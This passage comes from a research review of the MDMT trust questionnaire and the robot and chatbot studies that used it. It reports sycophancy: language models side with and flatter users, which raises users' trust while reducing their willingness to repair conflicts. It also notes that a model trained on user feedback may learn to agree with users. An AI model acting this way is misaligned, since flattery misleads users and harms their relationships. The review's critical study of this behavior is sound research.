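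Removing the option to reject items had no significant effect on average scores. For the evacuation robot, the average moral score was 4.03 out of 7 with or without the option. For the game robot, it was 3.20 with the option and 3.43 without. This is somewhat reassuring about older studies that forced people to answer, but each group had only 30 to 35 people. Judging by the reported standard deviations, the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of half a point for the game robot.

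A stable average can also hide differences in how people interpret a word. If one person rates the robot's honesty at 7 because it can't lie, and another rates it at 1 because it has no feelings, the average is 4, the same as if both had thought it moderately honest. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues similarly warn that people may redefine words like "honest" for robots in different ways.

The MDMT's "Does Not Fit" option deals with part of this problem, since nobody has to rate a word they find meaningless. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, praises the option for making the questionnaire easier to use with automation as well as robots. Malle and Ullman report that simpler robots routinely get more "Does Not Fit" answers, particularly on the moral words, as one would expect if people use the option sensibly.

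But the "Does Not Fit" option doesn't help with people who give a number and mean something unusual by it. The participant who thinks robots cannot be disingenuous would have no reason to choose it, because to that person "genuine" fits very well. The option also complicates the search for dimensions, because correlations between moral items, like averages, are calculated only from people who rated those items. Researchers could learn more by asking a few respondents to explain their ratings, as Chita-Tegmark and colleagues did in their first study.

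### Written scenarios and real robots

Korpan objects that Ullman and Malle validated the MDMT by giving people one sentence about a robot, then another, and comparing the ratings. A questionnaire that works this way may not work when people deal with an actual robot. Someone who reads that a robot succeeds 4 times out of 10 knows its exact success rate, but a hospital patient being lifted by a robot has to estimate it from a few lifts, while also noticing the robot's voice, its speed and how firmly it grips.

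Law and colleagues describe earlier research that gives this worry some support. People who watched a robot give instructions preferred it to hedge its commands, but people who took part in the interaction preferred it to be direct. Those studies concerned liking, not trust, but they show that observers and participants can judge the same behavior in opposite ways.

Written scenarios make it easier to test whether Benevolent and Reliable are separate. The researcher has to change the robot's kindness and leave everything else alone, which is hard to do with a real robot. A robot that arrives late to lift a patient, for example, may seem both unreliable and uncaring. It makes sense to use both methods, and researchers have begun to give the MDMT to people who meet physical robots. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), which analyzed data from 14 people, found that moral trust fell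 significantly after the robot violated trust, but performance trust did not. Ren and Belpaeme, however, found that moral trust rose as performance trust fell.

### The scale database's ratings

The HRI Scale Database at George Mason University gives v1 a checklist score of 62% and v2 a score of 23%. The v2 score is low mostly because the 2023 article is short and leaves much of the evidence to Ullman's dissertation. According to the database's *Why didn't my scale get a 100% rating?*, a scale loses points whether its developers skipped an analysis or just left it out of the paper, and a low score does not mean that researchers should avoid the scale.

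Some of the missing points are still informative. The guideline is at least ten participants per item in the initial set, but the sorting study behind v2 had 92 people for 41 terms, or about two per term. Other marks look harsh. For example, the HRI Scale Database gives the article no credit for reporting reliability, even though the article states the range of alphas.

The reviewers gave neither version the point for a test of validity. For v1, they rated the 2021 book chapter, and the database scores each paper separately, so the 2019 experiment may not have counted. Law and colleagues, including Malle, also describe the validation of v1 as limited.

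v1 scores in the middle among trust questionnaires. The HRI Scale Database gives 85% to a scale for trust in industrial robots, 46% to Jian's checklist for automation and 31% to the 40-item Trust Perception Scale. These figures are a reasonable guide to how much a reader can check in each paper, but not to which questionnaire would best predict whether a patient accepts a lift.

The database's policy is to link to translations of a scale, but it lists none for either version of the MDMT. It is therefore unclear whether speakers of other languages would group the words in the same way. Some languages, for instance, may not have separate words for "candid" and "sincere".

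Pooling data from existing studies may be a cheaper way to get independent evidence than running new ones. In a talk for SIPS (2026), a conference on improving psychological research, a team that includes two of the database's creators proposed combining public data from studies that used a scale in its original form and running a confirmatory factor analysis on the ratings. They tried this on two widely used robot scales and found only moderate support for the dimensions the developers had proposed. The same could be done for the MDMT if researchers published each participant's rating of every word, including the "Does Not Fit" answers. Ullman and Malle had a similar plan in 2019, when they asked users of v1 to email them so they could validate the questionnaire together.

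## What have studies of robots and chatbots found with the questionnaire?

Researchers who use the MDMT usually change one thing about a robot or chatbot and compare people's ratings. Separate scores for performance trust and moral trust are most useful when they diverge, as they might if a robot does its job well but treats someone badly. The experimenters often programmed the machine themselves, so they know what it did and can also compare people's impressions with its actual behavior.

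### Teaching a robot, and watching one

In 2023, Vivienne Chi and Malle at Brown ran an experiment in which 220 people taught a simulated robot over 15 trials and updated their trust as it learned. Malle describes trust in robots that people teach as very well calibrated, because it follows the robot's current performance, its record so far and the difficulty of the task.

In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) compared people who taught a virtual robot with people who only supervised it. The robot was learning to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, and over 15 trials it went from frequent mistakes to almost none. Teachers' trust held up better during the early mistakes. They also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and took more credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly. The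 experimenters controlled the robot's performance, so the teachers' greater trust did not come from having a better robot.

Law and colleagues used the first, 16-item version of the MDMT to study how people judge a robot they only watch. In a 20-second video, a person's computer screen goes dark and a nearby robot explains how to fix it. In half of the versions of the video, the robot also puts its hand on the person's shoulder for about a second and a half.

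The first of their three online experiments had 538 usable responses. Average moral trust was 4.40 out of 7 among people who saw the touch and 3.96 among those who did not. Performance trust was also higher with the touch, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper prints the same performance mean, 4.85, for both groups, but its other averages imply about 4.64 for the group that saw no touch.) Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.27 for moral trust and 0.16 for performance trust. These effects are too close together to show that touch affects moral trust in particular.

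The touch seems to have raised trust by making the robot look comforting, since it had no separate effect once Law and colleagues accounted for how comforting people found the robot. In some versions the robot rudely asked "What have you done wrong". People found this less comforting, but it had no significant effect on trust.

The result was also inconsistent across experiments. In the second experiment, 51 people first saw a photo of the robot and the person shaking hands, and the touch had no significant effect on trust. The third had 335 usable responses, and the touch again made no difference among the roughly 110 people who learned nothing about the robot's purpose. Other participants read that the robot was designed either to please customers or to enter information efficiently. Among those who had not seen the handshake, the touch lowered moral trust from 4.38 to 3.52 and performance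 trust from 4.97 to 3.93. The touch made the robot seem less capable even though its advice worked in every version.

In his talk, Malle also lists his laboratory's finding that trust in people and robots responds to the justifications they give, even when there is moral disagreement. For example, a patient might think a robot was wrong to wake her for her medicine but trust it more after hearing its reason. The talk gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. It would also matter whether the stated reason was the real one, which a listener usually can't check.

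### Robots that betray or tease

*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* describes a Danish experiment in which Matouš Jelínek and Kerstin Fischer had people play a guessing game with a 32-centimetre humanoid robot. The robot mimed or described words, and its partner could win a chocolate by guessing correctly or lose it by guessing wrong. Participants filled in the MDMT after each of five stages. The robot first showed that it knew the game, then referred to objects in the room, then explained its limitations. In the fourth stage it became mean or began playing against its partner, and in the last it apologised and behaved well again.

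Jelínek and Fischer excluded ten of the 24 participants because of technical problems with the robot. Among the other 14, moral trust fell significantly between the first stage and the betrayal (*p* = .003), but performance trust did not change significantly (*p* = .07). Overall trust rose significantly after the apology.

With so few people, a *p*-value of .07 is weak evidence that performance trust held steady, so we can't conclude that people thought the robot had become nasty but was as capable as before. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, and the apology came at the same time as better behavior, so we can't tell which of the two restored trust.

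A better test would violate one kind of trust at a time. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) describes a search game designed to do this, in which a robot teammate violates either performance trust or moral trust. After each round, before learning which targets the robot collected, participants decide whether to count its score. They also fill in the MDMT, so researchers can compare how people rate the robot with whether they depend on it.

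Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, studied a friendlier kind of deception. Turkish ice cream vendors tease customers by holding out a cone on a long rod and then pulling it away. Kim and colleagues built a robot arm that does this with an imitation cone, and reported data from 90 of the 91 people they recruited. Each person received the cone once directly and once after five tricks, in random order and without warning of the tricks. After each handover, participants completed the second version of the MDMT, but on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") instead of the usual 0 to 7.

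| Subscale | Change with the tricks | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Fell | .50 |
| Competent | Rose | .06 |
| Ethical | Fell | .15 |
| Transparent | Fell | .36 |
| Benevolent | Fell | .27 |

Partial η² is η² with variation due to other factors set aside. The rise in competence was small and was not significant within any of the three groups that saw short, medium or long versions of the tricks. Still, Reliable and Competent scores moved in opposite directions. People apparently thought the robot was skilful at not giving them the cone. The five subscales are worth reporting separately in cases like this because a single performance score would have hidden the difference.

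Participants also found the tricks more enjoyable and engaging, but felt less safe. The lower reliability ratings seem fair, since the robot pulled the cone away when people reached for it. The lower ratings for ethics and benevolence seem less clearly deserved, because the robot was playing a joke and then offered the cone.

*Intent-Handover* (2025) also tested robots that hand objects to people and used a scale from 1 to 7, but it kept only the Competent, Reliable and Benevolent subscales. Its Benevolent scores don't measure moral trust as a whole, because a robot that seems kind may still seem evasive.

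### Before and after meeting a robot

People seem to begin with higher expectations of a robot's performance than of its character. Ren and Belpaeme gave participants the second version of the MDMT before and after they interacted with a social robot. Before the interaction, Reliable scores were significantly higher than Ethical, Transparent and Benevolent scores. After it, moral trust had risen, while Competent scores had fallen significantly (*p* = .025). Perhaps participants had hoped for a more capable robot and knew too little about its character to rate it highly before they met it.

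Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in *What's on your mind?*, using a different questionnaire that separates cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is competent and reliable, from affective trust, the belief that it genuinely cares about you. Forty people discussed personal concerns with a robot over three rounds of a card-reading game. Cognitive trust developed early, and affective trust developed more gradually. Both were higher when the robot had a lively face, used warm language and referred to earlier conversations.

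Affective trust only partly overlaps with the MDMT's moral trust, since a robot can seem honest without seeming to care. The two studies therefore support each other only loosely. Ning and colleagues also scripted the robot's warmth, having it thank one group for being a "research buddy" and the other for their participation.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Language models often agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. They then ran two experiments on how sycophancy affects users.

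In the reading experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

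Participants rated the chatbot using ten words, two for each subscale of the second version, on the original 0-to-7 scale. One of the words, "truthful", is not among that version's 20 items. The table shows how people who saw the sycophantic answers differed from those who saw the others.

| Measure | Reading experiment | Live experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | 6% higher | 8% higher |
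| Moral trust | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In the live experiment, the differences in trust were a little under half a point on the scale. Here the separate scores rose together, even though taking someone's side is little evidence of being meticulous. People may have liked the answers and therefore rated everything about the chatbot more highly, since they also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher.

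Style also mattered in the reading experiment, where some replies were plain and others sounded like a close friend. If the regression used the plain style as its baseline, as seems likely, taking the user's side raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply was plain and by almost nothing when it was friendly. A friendly tone may have produced some of the same trust even when the reply didn't take the user's side.

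The live experiment compared the sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect users' dislike of a chatbot that kept condemning them. To find out how much trust sycophancy adds, researchers would also need a chatbot that judges each story on its merits.

### Do warning labels help?

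If people trust sycophantic chatbots too much, one remedy is to warn them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such warnings with 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The basic banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the impact banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

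Participants then completed the second version of the MDMT on its original scale. The table gives each label's effect compared with no label, as Cohen's *d*.

| Label | Moral trust | Performance trust | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
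| Impact | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The sycophancy and impact labels significantly lowered both kinds of trust, but no label significantly changed people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see a chatbot and how much it influences them. They suggest that sycophancy may influence people by making them feel understood and cared for, a feeling the labels did not reduce. People may also accept that a warning applies to others but doubt that it applies to them.

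The gap is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The impact label had a significant effect on performance trust (−0.11) but not on belief in being right (−0.09), though the two effects were almost the same size. Before the study, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider important, and the data do not rule out an effect of that size on belief in being right. The evidence for a gap is stronger for willingness to repair, at least with the impact label, whose effect there was close to zero. The effects on trust were also small, so the labels may have been too weak to change much.

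Even so, a chatbot with a lower trust score doesn't necessarily have less influence. A person can rate it as less honest and still leave the conversation feeling they don't need to apologise.

### High scores and deserved trust

The sycophancy experiments show why Malle and Ullman call the MDMT a measure of perceived trustworthiness. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues fixed each chatbot's verdict on the user's conflict before the user typed anything. Neither verdict was based on the conflict itself, so users had no good reason to rate one chatbot as more truthful than the other. They still gave higher moral trust scores to the one that agreed with them. They also called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the other, which suggests that they did not notice the bias.

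The Danish robot raises a similar problem. An operator controlled it throughout, so the spite and remorse that participants rated were scripted.

To learn whether trust is deserved, researchers need evidence about the machine's behavior that doesn't come from the people rating it. For example, they could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side, and see whether it sides with the user both times. The nurse who checked the lifting robot's log against camera footage had this kind of evidence.

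Even then, they could not say that a score was correct, because a Reliable score of 5 does not correspond to any particular success rate. But they could check whether better behavior leads to higher scores, as Malle says it does when people teach robots. They could also check whether scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a hand on a shoulder or a reply that flatters the user.

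### Malle's proposals for language models

In a 2025 talk, Malle asked whether it makes sense to treat language models as agents that can be trustworthy, which moral attributes we would want them to have, and what it would take to build them. His answers are research proposals that he has not yet tested.

On the first question, Malle is mainly interested in when people do treat language models this way. There is some reason to expect many will, since about 70% of people in earlier research considered robots and AI suitable targets for blame. But Malle notes that there were not yet data on which mental capacities people attribute to AI.

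He proposes the MDMT's three moral dimensions (ethical, transparent and benevolent) as the attributes, possibly with social virtues such as patience and modesty. He suggests studying which situations require each attribute, given the user's goals and vulnerabilities and the model's role. For instance, someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may need candor more than kindness.

Building the attributes would be harder. An ethical model would need what Malle calls norm competence, which means representing the norms of particular communities and situations, including how strongly each applies, and continually updating them from feedback. A transparent model would have to monitor itself, explain itself and be truthful. A benevolent one would need good manners, suitable goals, empathy and the ability to take another person's perspective. Malle leaves open whether language models can do all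 this.

He suggests behavior trees for the underlying control system. These are explicit branching plans that determine what a machine does in each situation and which actions take priority, and people can update them easily. In an ongoing project, human teachers refine the trees by adding new actions and changing the priority of familiar ones.

The sycophancy results suggest a difficulty with learning norms from feedback. Users rated sycophantic answers as better, so a model that learns from their immediate reactions may learn to agree with them. If a user asks about a quarrel, the person best placed to correct the model is often the other party, who isn't in the conversation to give feedback.
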